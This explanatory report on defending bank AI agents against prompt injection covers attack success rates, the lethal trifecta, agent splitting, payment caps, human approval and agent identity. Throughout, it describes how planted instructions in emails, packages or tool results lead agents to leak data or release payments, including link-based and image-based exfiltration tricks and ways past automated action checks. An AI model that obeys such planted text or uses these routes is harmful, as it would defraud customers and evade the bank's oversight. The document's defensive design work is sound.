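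OpenAI uses its own tests, so its figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in August that attacks hidden in material from a tool succeeded 2.9% to 3.8% of the time on average, depending on which of its three GPT-5.6 models it tested. When the attacker posed as the user and typed instructions directly, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was only about 0.05%. The higher figures matter more for the example agent because its chat channel, code and database records all reach it through tools.

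These numbers go out of date within months. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's next models in November. The rates also depend heavily on the test, as Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show.

| Test of Fable 5.1, without dedicated injection filters | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Controlling a computer screen, against an attacker that adapts | 0.07% |
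| Fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's contests | 0.1% |
| Browsing the web, with attacks first developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% |
| Coding, against an attacker that had trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% |
| Coding, against a stronger attacker with longer training | 56.87% |

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones. The attacker in the last row is a program that improves through practice. It had trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, and it got 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With extra filters, the share of successful attempts fell to 12.8%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

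The test is harsher than most real attacks because an outsider wouldn't know how the bank had set up its agent, and hundreds of attempts might attract attention. A former employee or supplier would know more about the setup.

The 57% has another unusual cause. When Fable 5.1's safety filter for cybersecurity topics triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened with about 64% of the requests in the test. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So a bank that chooses a model for its low injection rate needs to know which model will answer, including when a filter or an outage sends the request elsewhere.

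### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker can send the same email again, or a slightly different one, with almost no effort. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose an attacker sends the example agent 20 emails a day, mixed in with its 400 enquiries, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is about 2% on the first day, 45% after 30 days and 86% after 100 days. If each email instead has a 3% chance, close to OpenAI's figures for attacks through tools, the chance of at least one success is 46% on the first day.

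Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula probably overstates the danger from repetition. In FinVault, a single attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 7.4% of the time. The formula predicts that eight attacks would exploit about 46% of the weaknesses, but they exploited only 20.6%, because successes clustered on certain weaknesses and all eight attacks failed on others. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, shows the same pattern over more attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in a screen-control test succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, while the formula predicts almost exactly 100%.

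Repeating the attack still made success several times more likely in both cases. A bank can't tell in advance whether its own agent has a weakness that repeated attempts can exploit. An attacker who learns from each failure, like the trained program in Anthropic's test, should do better than one who resends the same message.

An attack with even a 0.1% chance of success is worthwhile because emails cost so little to send. If a successful email releases a held $5,000 payment that belongs to the attacker, each email sent is worth $5 on average. The attacker can also send the same email to many banks at once.

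None of these rates is the probability that a particular bank will be breached, as TechRepublic cautions about OpenAI's figures. That probability also depends on how many people attack the bank, how well they know its systems and how soon someone notices. The rates don't measure the size of the loss, which depends mostly on what the agent can access.

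## Deciding how much authority an agent may hold

A bank can't count on its agent resisting every planted instruction, so it has to decide how much the agent will be able to do when one succeeds. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) argues that banks need to consider more than an agent's capabilities and also work out the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. The bank has to decide whether the example agent, which reads strangers' email, should also be able to release money and, if so, how much.

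### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text that tells it to fetch the data and send it to them. Taking away any one of the three stops the theft. For example, an agent that can't send anything out may still obey the attacker, but the data stays inside.

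Willison prefers removing a capability from an agent to relying on filters that try to catch attacks. Sellers of these filters often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in security because attackers can keep trying. Removing a capability works even when the attacker has fooled the model.

However, it is easy to overlook a way for data to get out. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his later comments, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May 2026. Without approval, the agent could email only its own user, but those emails could contain images stored on outside websites. When the user opened an email, their computer requested the images, and those requests could carry data to an attacker.

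The trifecta is about stolen data, and a bank also has to worry about an agent that releases a payment without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

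A session ends when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta advises against letting the agent act without human approval or another reliable check on its actions.

The example agent has all three, and it would have them with the shared mailbox alone.

| What the example agent can use | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive data or systems | Changes or outside messages |
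|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Yes, anyone can write to it | Yes, customers' letters | Yes, replies |
| Chat channel | Yes, when staff paste in customers' messages | Yes, case discussions | No |
| Customer records | Possibly, where customers supplied the text | Yes | No |
| Code repository | Possibly, in comments and packages | Yes | Yes, changes to report scripts |
| Payment release | Yes, payment reference lines | Yes | Yes, released payments |

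JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, uses the trifecta to decide how strong its safeguards should be. It wrote in March 2026 that read-only agents merit lighter guardrails, while those that combine all three capabilities need "robust, continuous enforcement and oversight". Its third capability is the authority to act externally, which would include paying someone. Willison wants to remove one of the capabilities, but JPMorganChase accepts that some agents will have all three. The post doesn't give specific limits for either kind of agent, so another bank could adopt the principle and still set the limits too high.

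### Splitting the example agent in two

The bank can break up the dangerous combination by replacing the example agent with two agents. One, the reading agent, can read the mailbox and the chat channel, but it can't send email, open customer records or release payments. It can only fill in a short form with a payment's reference number and a question from a fixed list, such as "Why is this payment late?"

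Ordinary software checks that the number belongs to a real payment and passes the form to a payments agent. This second agent can look up the customer and the payment, release the payment if it is in order, and choose a standard reply. The software then sends the reply to the email address on the customer's record.

The reading agent handles untrustworthy input and private letters, but it can't change anything or write to outsiders. The payments agent can act on sensitive systems, but it never receives text written by outsiders. To ensure this, the software also has to remove such text, including the reference line, from the payment record.

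Suppose a fraudster emails an instruction to release a held payment and send back other customers' records. Even if the agent that reads the email obeys, it can only fill in the form. The payments agent will then look at the fraudster's payment, as it would after an honest question, but the fraudster cannot give it a reason to release the money.

Separating the reading agent from the payments agent works only if the form passed between them stays this narrow. If the reading agent could add a summary in its own words, it could copy the planted instruction into the summary, and the payments agent would read it. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what they pass to each other.

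Neither agent needs access to the code repository. A separate program can produce the daily reports, so that nothing that reads email from strangers can also edit a script that the build pipeline runs.

These limits make the agents less useful. The payments agent can't check a customer's original instruction in the mailbox, and the standard replies won't answer every question, so staff have to handle the rest.

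Sometimes one agent can do the whole task if its access changes partway through. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A bank's research agent could work this way, reading news about a company and then the bank's own files on it.

Meta also warns that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The payments agent could misread a record and release a fraudulent payment even if it had read nothing written by an attacker, so the bank still needs to limit how much the agent can release.

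### Whether useful agents need all three

One objection to these rules is that the most useful bank agents need all three properties. An agent that answers customers has to read their messages, look up their accounts and reply. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people underestimate how much the trifecta limits what businesses can do with agents, since customer emails and supplier documents are untrusted and customer records and invoices are private. Meta concedes that some uses people want won't easily fit its rule, such as background processes where stopping for a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

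Splitting the example agent into separate agents partly addresses this. The task needs all three properties, but for routine questions no single agent needs all of them. Unusual questions are harder to handle because they don't fit a fixed form.

A bank can also narrow a property it can't remove. Willison thinks the outward channel is usually the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful. A customer-service agent has to reply to people outside the bank, but the bank can make sure each reply goes only to the customer whose record the agent looked up. A fraudster who writes from their own address then can't receive anyone else's data.

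Partial restrictions can have gaps. Willison describes one in Anthropic's Claude, which could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. A researcher built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

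Some developers now think automated checks have largely solved the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that reviews each action of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and blocks risky ones. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. With the check on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's coding agent with a similar check.

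This is a strong result, but testers could plausibly see zero successes in 72 scenarios even if up to about 4% of similar scenarios had a weakness. (At 4%, the chance of missing it in all 72 would be 0.96^72, or about 5%.) Real attackers can also choose scenarios that the testers didn't think of. Willison suggests one in which the instructions for testing a program tell the agent to download a package, and the package steals the data. The command looks routine, and he doesn't see how an automated check could stop it.

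A bank could reasonably rely on such a check for an agent that drafts internal summaries. For an agent that can release money, the check is better used alongside the split than in place of it, because one successful attack could be expensive and the split doesn't depend on recognizing the attack.

### The Five Eyes advice and what banks do

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance are more cautious. In their May 2026 guidance, they advise organizations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and considering whether a simpler solution would do, such as eliminating a low-value process.

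A bank could follow the advice on access and still run the example agent by giving it one customer's record at a time instead of all 2 million. Under the advice on tasks, the bank couldn't run the agent at all, because customer records are sensitive and releasing held payments is risky, and it couldn't use agents for most other banking work either.

But the same guidance explains how to supervise dangerous actions. For high-stakes ones, the agencies recommend both agreement among several agents and a person's approval. They evidently expect some organizations to go beyond low-risk tasks, and they advise caution until security practices and standards mature.

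Large banks have already gone further. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that agents at the Swiss bank UBS gather information from meetings, accounts and emails, and can carry out trades and money transfers once an advisor approves. This is close to the supervision Meta recommends for agents with all three properties. BNY gives its "digital employees" their own logins and a human manager who checks their work. Morgan Stanley says it will keep human oversight at all times and give agents no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

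In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, more than a third of organizations with agents already let them act alone in at least some situations. Evident's *How to unchain your agent* reports that the number of agentic tools at 50 banks the company tracks had nearly doubled since the third quarter of the previous year, although fewer than half were in full production. The controls Reuters reported in November bring banks closer to the agencies' advice on access, but not their advice on tasks.

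The agencies have a good case. Agents behave unpredictably, standards are immature, and a misused agent works under a trusted identity, so its actions can look legitimate in the logs. The agencies have nothing to sell, unlike many of the companies that publish advice on agents. But slower work doesn't hurt the agencies, which may make it easier for them to recommend putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

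Banks can reply that their staff also make mistakes and fall for fraud, and that they already know how to limit people's authority over money. A junior employee may handle sensitive records without being able to send a large payment alone. Evident argues that governance is holding banks back because their rules haven't kept up with what agents can do. That argument supports expanding the use of agents only if banks update their rules first.

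The agencies seem right about access, but "low-risk tasks only" is too blunt a rule for a bank because one enquiry can involve both a harmless action and a dangerous one. Elsewhere in their guidance, the agencies offer a better method of classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it. Looking up the status of one payment does little harm. Releasing a payment may be impossible to undo because the recipient can move the money on, so the example agent needs the tightest limits there.

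### Caps and rate limits

At 60 releases an hour, the example agent could release $300,000 an hour, or $2.4 million in an eight-hour day, if enough payments are waiting. A rate limit restricts the number of actions in a given time. If the bank lowered the limit from 60 releases an hour to 4, the agent could release $20,000 an hour on average, or $160,000 in eight hours. The lower limit would rarely delay genuine work, which involves only about 8 releases a day. But a rate limit doesn't restrict the size of each payment, so it wouldn't stop a single payment of $1 million.

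A value cap limits the total amount the agent can release in a day. The 8 genuine releases come to about $40,000 a day, so a cap of $50,000 covers them and leaves room for two more of average size. This cap lowers the daily maximum from $2.4 million to $50,000. On a day with several unusually large payments, the genuine total may exceed the cap. An employee then has to release the rest under their own login, and some customers wait longer.

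A patient thief could stay under the daily cap. If genuine releases use $40,000 a day, the thief can take the other $10,000 without delaying any customer's payment, which adds up to $210,000 over a month of 21 working days. If the bank adds a monthly cap of $900,000, genuine releases will use $840,000 of it, so the thief can take only $60,000 before the cap stops payments and somebody investigates.

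The cap should apply to all copies of the agent together. If the bank runs five copies to handle a busy period and each has its own $50,000 daily cap, the bank could lose $250,000 a day.

Caps are useful for data as well. The agent needs about 400 customer records a day, so the bank might allow 500. Copying all 2 million would then take 4,000 days, or about 11 years. The cap has to apply to records rather than queries, because one query can return the whole table. For coding agents, Willison recommends that any credentials they can access belong to accounts outside the live systems, with strict spending limits.

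As with any limit on an agent, the bank has to enforce these in software outside the model.

### Approval by a second person

Maker-checker adapts easily to agents. The agent prepares the payment, and an employee approves it. To save time, a bank might require approval only for payments above a threshold, such as $10,000, and let smaller ones go through immediately.

A threshold alone is easy to evade. A thief who wants to move $100,000 can submit eleven payments of about $9,100 instead of one. The example agent can't split a payment, because its tool accepts only a reference number, but the person who submits the payments can. Under the original rate limit, the agent could release 60 payments of $9,999 in an hour without approval, almost $600,000 in total. The daily cap stops this after the fifth payment.

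| Limits on the agent | Most it could release in eight hours without approval |
|---|---|
| 60 releases an hour, with payments of average size | $2.4 million |
| 60 releases an hour and a $10,000 approval threshold, with payments of $9,999 | About $4.8 million |
| $50,000 daily cap | $50,000, possibly in one payment |
| $50,000 daily cap and $10,000 approval threshold | $50,000, in payments of $10,000 or less |

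The threshold is still useful alongside the cap, because it prevents the agent from spending the whole day's allowance on one bad payment. The cap should include payments an employee has approved, in case the employee approved them without looking.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise an attacker could plant text that causes the agent to rate its own request as routine. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. This may add less protection than it appears to, because two agents that run on the same model and read the same email could be misled by the same planted text. A checking agent is more useful if it sees only the payment record.

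### Whether people read what they approve

The best figures on how often people approve an agent's actions come from programmers. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before it runs, and Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading them.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. At some point in each session, the company replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

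In the study, the testers would have added little to the automated check. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, so using both would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects and had little to lose. A bank employee who approves payments has training, a name on the record and perhaps some experience of fraud, and may do much better. Still, bank employees could develop the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Deloitte warns of rubber-stamping and missed anomalies in banks, especially in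 high-volume work, but it describes a possible risk and did not measure it.

If ten fraudulent payments of $5,000 reached an employee who caught them at the testers' average rate, the bank would lose about $43,000 of the $50,000. At the rate for people who had already seen 50 requests, it would lose $47,500. In either case, the cap would limit the loss far more than the employee would.

Human approval works better when fewer actions need it. The example agent handles 400 enquiries a day, and an employee who had to approve every reply would soon stop reading them. But the agent makes only about 8 genuine releases a day, so the bank could drop the $10,000 threshold and have an employee approve every release. If an attack then produced 60 requests in an hour, the employee should notice from the number alone that something was wrong.

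People also seem to examine a decision more closely when they can understand it as a whole. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans it presented. They may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they must have read them. A bank can ask "Should this customer's $8,000 payment go to this new account?" instead of asking for approval of each database query.

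The employee reviewing a held payment needs facts that the agent didn't write. A compromised agent can describe a fraudulent payment as a routine correction, so the approval screen should take the amount, the recipient and the reason for the hold directly from the payment system. The employee also needs time to check and permission to refuse. If the bank judges employees by how quickly they clear the queue, they will learn to approve payments without checking them.

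A bank can test whether its own approvals work by repeating the experiment. It can occasionally insert a fake payment that an attentive employee should refuse, make sure no money moves if someone approves it, and count how many fakes employees catch.

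## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

Splitting the example agent into a reading agent and a payments agent works only if the bank's other systems can distinguish them. If both log in with the same credential, the payment system will let either one release a payment. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, meaning an account that only it uses, and credentials that expire soon after use.

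### Whose login the agent uses

An agent can borrow an employee's login, share a service account (an account for software rather than a person), or have its own identity.

Letting an agent use an employee's login is often the quickest way to set it up. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. The bank's records then show the employee's name beside everything the agent does, which makes it hard to prove who made a payment. Borrowed logins can also defeat maker-checker, the rule that one person prepares a payment and another approves it. Suppose one agent prepares a payment under Ana's login and another approves it under Ben's. The payment system records two people, but neither has looked at the payment.

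DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* points out that agents sharing a service account all look the same in the records. The account also needs enough access for all of them, so if the reading agent, the payments agent and the program that writes the daily reports shared one, it would recombine the access that the bank had just split up.

| | Employee's login | Shared service account | Agent's own identity |
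|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the records | The employee | The account, whichever agent used it | The agent |
| Access the agent gets | Everything the employee can open | Everything that any agent on the account needs | What the bank grants that agent |
| What a thief gets if the credential leaks | The employee's access, under the employee's name | The access of every agent on the account | One agent's access |
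| What stops when the bank cancels the credential | The agent and the employee's own work | Every agent on the account | One agent |

DataRobot sells software for running agents, but a bank can check these differences in its own systems. An agent with its own identity can still have too much access. The agent in the original example could have its own account and be able to query all 2 million customer records.

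### Tokens that name both the employee and the agent

When an agent works for an employee, the system it calls needs to identify both of them. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, has an extension for this called token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the receiving system can't tell the agent from the employee, whereas under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the employee's representative.

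Suppose Ana is handling a question that the standard replies don't cover, and she asks the payments agent for the customer's record.

1. Ana signs in to the bank's identity system, which issues a token as proof.
2. The program around the agent sends Ana's token to the authorization server, the service that issues access tokens. It adds a second token that proves which agent is asking, and specifies the system and the kind of access it wants.
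3. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can include a field called "may_act" that identifies an agent with permission to do so.
4. The server issues a new, narrower token that names both Ana and the agent.
5. The program sends the new token to the customer database along with the query. The database checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it. It then checks that both Ana and the agent have permission to read the record, and refuses if either does not.

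The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | What it records | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Whom the agent is acting for | Ana |
| act | Who is acting | Payments agent |
| aud | The system that should accept the token | Customer database |
| scope | What the token permits | Read customer records |
| exp | When the token expires | 15 minutes after issue |

This avoids the problem of a connector that logs in with its own powerful account and hides the employee's permissions from the database. The standard only defines how to request the token and record the delegation, so the bank still has to set up the database to apply both sets of permissions.

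It's also easy to get impersonation by mistake. If the program leaves out the agent's token in step 2, the new token can't name the agent, and the records will show only Ana. Even if the program sends both tokens, the new one may not include both names, depending on the server's settings, so a bank should inspect the tokens its server issues.

Tokens are less reliable when one agent passes work to another. A token can list the earlier agents, but Jones and colleagues say receiving systems should ignore that list when deciding on access. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at JPMorgan Chase, note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the list, and they propose six formats for it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds similar inconsistency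 across token types. Both documents are drafts, so agents that a bank buys from different suppliers may record delegation differently.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can change files on all of a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

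A delegated token could prevent this, because the system holding the logs would check the insider's permissions as well as the agent's. It wouldn't have stopped the EchoLeak email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot was working for an employee who had permission to open the files, so a token naming that employee would have passed that check. A delegated token identifies the person the agent is working for, but that person may not have written the instruction the agent is following.

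Customer enquiries are harder still, because a customer who sends an email hasn't signed in and the agent has to use its own authority. The bank can limit that authority to one case by having ordinary software request a token when it passes the form to the payments agent. The token covers only the customer whose payment is on the form, so an attacker who fools the agent can't use it to open anyone else's record.

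### Keeping credentials out of the model's view

A model can repeat anything it has read, so if its context contains a password or token, an attacker could plant an instruction that gets the model to email out the secret. The secret may also end up in the agent's logs, and NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected there.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the agent's credentials. The model writes its usual request, and the broker attaches the right token, sends the request to the outside system and returns only the result. The agent can use a customer database without the model seeing the token.

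The broker has to run somewhere the agent can't access, since a coding agent on the same machine might be able to read the broker's files. Project Navi, a company that commented on NIST's plans, proposes three separate containers (isolated environments for running software) for coding agents: one for the untrusted agent, one for the broker, and one for the program that carries out privileged commands. The separation makes sense for any agent that can run code, though the proposal is not an agreed standard.

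A broker makes credentials harder to steal but doesn't prevent their misuse. If a planted instruction causes the payments agent to request a release, the broker will attach a valid token unless the policy gateway rejects the request. The broker can itself become a confused deputy. It is also an attractive target because it holds many credentials in one place.

Employees can also bypass the broker by typing a password into the conversation. MCP's elicitation feature allows the user to be asked for more information partway through a task. NIST warns that it could be used to ask for credentials, and notes that MCP's own rules advise against using it for sensitive information. A bank should tell staff never to give an agent a password, even if the agent says it needs one to finish.

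### How long a credential should last

If a token lasts 15 minutes instead of 90 days, a thief has at most 15 minutes to use it. If a token is equally likely to leak at any point in its life, the thief has half its lifetime on average, which is seven and a half minutes instead of 45 days.

Under the daily cap of 500 customer records, a thief could copy about 45,000 records with the 90-day token if nobody noticed, but only about 500 with the 15-minute token. Without the cap, the shorter lifetime would hardly help, because 15 minutes is long enough to copy the whole table.

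Short-lived credentials are also safer when people forget to cancel them. Nobody cancelled the database password that a colleague pasted into the chat channel in March, but a 15-minute token would have expired on its own.

Short-lived tokens don't stop an attacker who works through the agent by planting instructions, because the agent will get a new token whenever the old one expires. A thief can also keep getting new access tokens by stealing the credential the agent uses to request them, such as a refresh token. Jones and colleagues say that token exchange typically doesn't issue a refresh token, but can do so when an agent has to work while the user is away. An agent that works overnight might therefore have 15-minute access tokens and a refresh token that lasts for weeks, so the bank needs to check both lifetimes.

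Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a method that ties each token to a private key. The agent's program signs every request with the key but never sends the key itself, so a thief can use the token only by stealing the key too.

Another reason to keep tokens short-lived is that cancelling Ana's original token doesn't automatically cancel the one the agent received in exchange. If the agent gets a 15-minute token at 10:00 and Ana loses her access at 10:05, the agent may be able to keep acting for her until 10:15.

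However, short-lived tokens make agents depend more on the authorization server. With 15-minute tokens, an agent needs about 32 in an eight-hour day for each system it uses continuously, and a server outage would stop its work within 15 minutes. The bank can choose different lifetimes for different actions. For high-impact actions, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends issuing credentials only when they are needed. The payments agent makes about 8 genuine releases a day, so issuing a new single-use token for each would add little work.

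### Keeping a register of agents

A bank can't cancel the credentials of an agent it has forgotten. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of trusted agents, denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. The comparison may reveal an unregistered agent, or one that has stopped running but still has working credentials. NIST warns that another agent could find and use those credentials.

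Each entry should include the agent's purpose, the systems it can use, its limits and a named owner who decides whether it still needs its access. If the owner leaves or changes jobs, the bank should suspend the agent until someone else takes over, because otherwise nobody may notice that its task has ended.

The register should also record the agent's code and model, since a model upgrade can change how the agent behaves. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) suggests linking each agent's identity to a digital signature of its current code and model, and checking that signature before every critical operation. An altered agent would then lose access until the bank approved the change. This is harder for a bank that rents its model from an AI company, because the bank may have to trust the company about which version is running.

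When a task ends, the bank has to remove the agent's account from every system that accepts it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests that SCIM, a standard for automatically creating and removing accounts across systems, could do this for agents. A token may still work after routine removal until it expires, so the bank also needs a faster way to revoke access in an emergency.

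### What banks and NIST are doing

BNY's "digital employees" are the clearest example of a named bank giving agents their own identities. The bank can record each agent's actions under its own name and hold the agent's human manager responsible for checking them. Even with a separate login and a manager, what a thief could do with an agent's stolen credential depends on what access the credential gives and how long it lasts.

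The unnamed US banks in the Reuters report are adding agents to the identity and access management systems they already use for staff. However, the Coalition for Secure AI warns that these systems are designed around long-lived human accounts, while an agent may exist only briefly and act for many people at once. If a bank gives an agent a staff account with a password that changes every 90 days, its records will show the right name, but a stolen password could work for up to 90 days.

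Banks have more control over their own agents than over customers' agents. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that five large US banks have restricted or blocked outside agents because they struggle to tell which activity the customer authorized. A bank can give each of its own agents an identity and refuse any agent without one.

NIST is also starting with agents that organizations run themselves. In February 2026, its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, asked for comments on a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines for protecting tokens, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

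The project's planned output is a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. In November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and is still open for feedback.

Banks can already use OAuth and other established standards, but these don't cover everything agents need. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarizes responses to a separate NIST inquiry, reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several respondents wanted agents to have unique credentials, limited permissions and access that can be revoked very quickly. Some, such as Okta, sell identity products and would benefit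 from such requirements. Booth and colleagues also ask how an organization can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict which actions an agent will need.

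## Limiting each action to what the task needs

The payments agent now has its own identity and short-lived tokens, but a token can still let it release a payment when the customer's enquiry doesn't require it. The bank also has to check each call against the agent's current task, using software that the model can't override.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a permission

Permissions limit an agent more reliably than instructions do, because the software that carries out each call checks them and rejects a forbidden call whatever the model has written. If a bank only instructs the agent never to release a payment held on suspicion of fraud, the model will usually obey, but the payment system will still accept a release. The money will then go out if the model misreads a record or follows a planted instruction.

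Training a model to refuse has the same weakness. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that computer security normally rests on parts that behave the same way every time, such as a processor feature that stops data from running as code. But a model trained never to do something may still do it, and how likely that is depends on what it has just read.

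Instructions are still useful because they keep the agent from wasting steps on calls that will fail, and they cover requirements a fixed rule can't express, such as making sure a reply answers the question.

### The payment rule

A policy gateway should refuse every call that no rule allows. The bank then has to list only the useful calls and doesn't need to foresee every harmful one. If it forgets a rule, staff will complain that the agent is stuck. For a release, the gateway can apply the bank's daily and monthly caps and its lower limit of 4 releases an hour.

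```
on request release_payment(reference):
    payment = payment_system.look_up(reference)
    refuse unless the caller is the payments agent
    refuse unless reference matches the current form
    refuse unless payment.customer matches the token
    refuse unless payment.hold_reason is "name mismatch"
    refuse if releases_in_last_hour >= 4
    refuse if released_today + payment.amount > $50,000
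    refuse if released_this_month + payment.amount > $900,000
    refuse unless an employee has approved this release
    add payment.amount to both totals and count the release
    release the payment

on any request without a rule:
    refuse
```

Suppose the agent has released $27,000 today and $410,000 this month, with one release in the last hour. It asks to release payment 4471, which is on hold because the account name didn't match. While handling another enquiry, it misreads the record and asks to release payment 4502, which the bank is holding for suspected fraud.

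| Check | Payment 4471, $8,000 | Payment 4502, $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Payments agent, pass | Payments agent, pass |
| Reference on the form | Matches, pass | Matches, pass |
| Customer in the token | Matches, pass | Matches, pass |
| Reason for the hold | Name mismatch, pass | Suspected fraud, refuse |
| Releases in the last hour | 1, pass | Not checked |
| Today's total | $35,000, pass | Not checked |
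| This month's total | $418,000, pass | Not checked |
| Employee's approval | Given, pass | Not checked |
| Result | Released | Refused |

Like the approval screen, the gateway takes the amount and the reason for the hold from the payment system. The employee approves last, so staff see only payments that have passed every other check. Staff still need to look, because a mismatched name can itself be a sign of fraud.

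The refusal should contain only the words "Pass this enquiry to staff." If it included the reason, the agent might repeat the bank's suspicion to the customer.

The gateway also has to check and update the totals in a single step. Suppose $35,000 has already been released that day, and two copies of the agent each ask to release $8,000 at the same moment. If both checks read the old total, both payments pass and the day's total reaches $51,000.

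A rule like this is possible because "release payment" has one clear meaning. A database login that lets the agent write its own queries is much harder to control, so the bank should replace it with a tool that takes a customer number. Agents that operate old banking software by clicking on a screen are harder still to control, because a click at a certain position has no fixed meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for web browsers that avoids this problem by applying its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website.

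### Progent: permissions for each task

Only the values on the form change in the payment rule from one enquiry to the next. An agent with more varied work needs different permissions for each task, and employees can't write new ones every few minutes. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the permissions and ordinary software enforces them.

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model turns the user's request into rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values the agent may put into it. For "Why is payment 4471 late?", one rule might allow a payment lookup only for reference 4471.
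2. The software checks every call. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule fails.
3. When a tool returns a result, the model can propose new rules. If payment 4471 turns out to belong to customer 88213, it might narrow "look up any customer" to that one record.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold, compares the old rules with the new ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only when *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Any other change needs approval.

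An attacker might fool the model into proposing access to outgoing email, but the proposal would still need approval. The bank can either have a person review each proposal or automatically reject them all.

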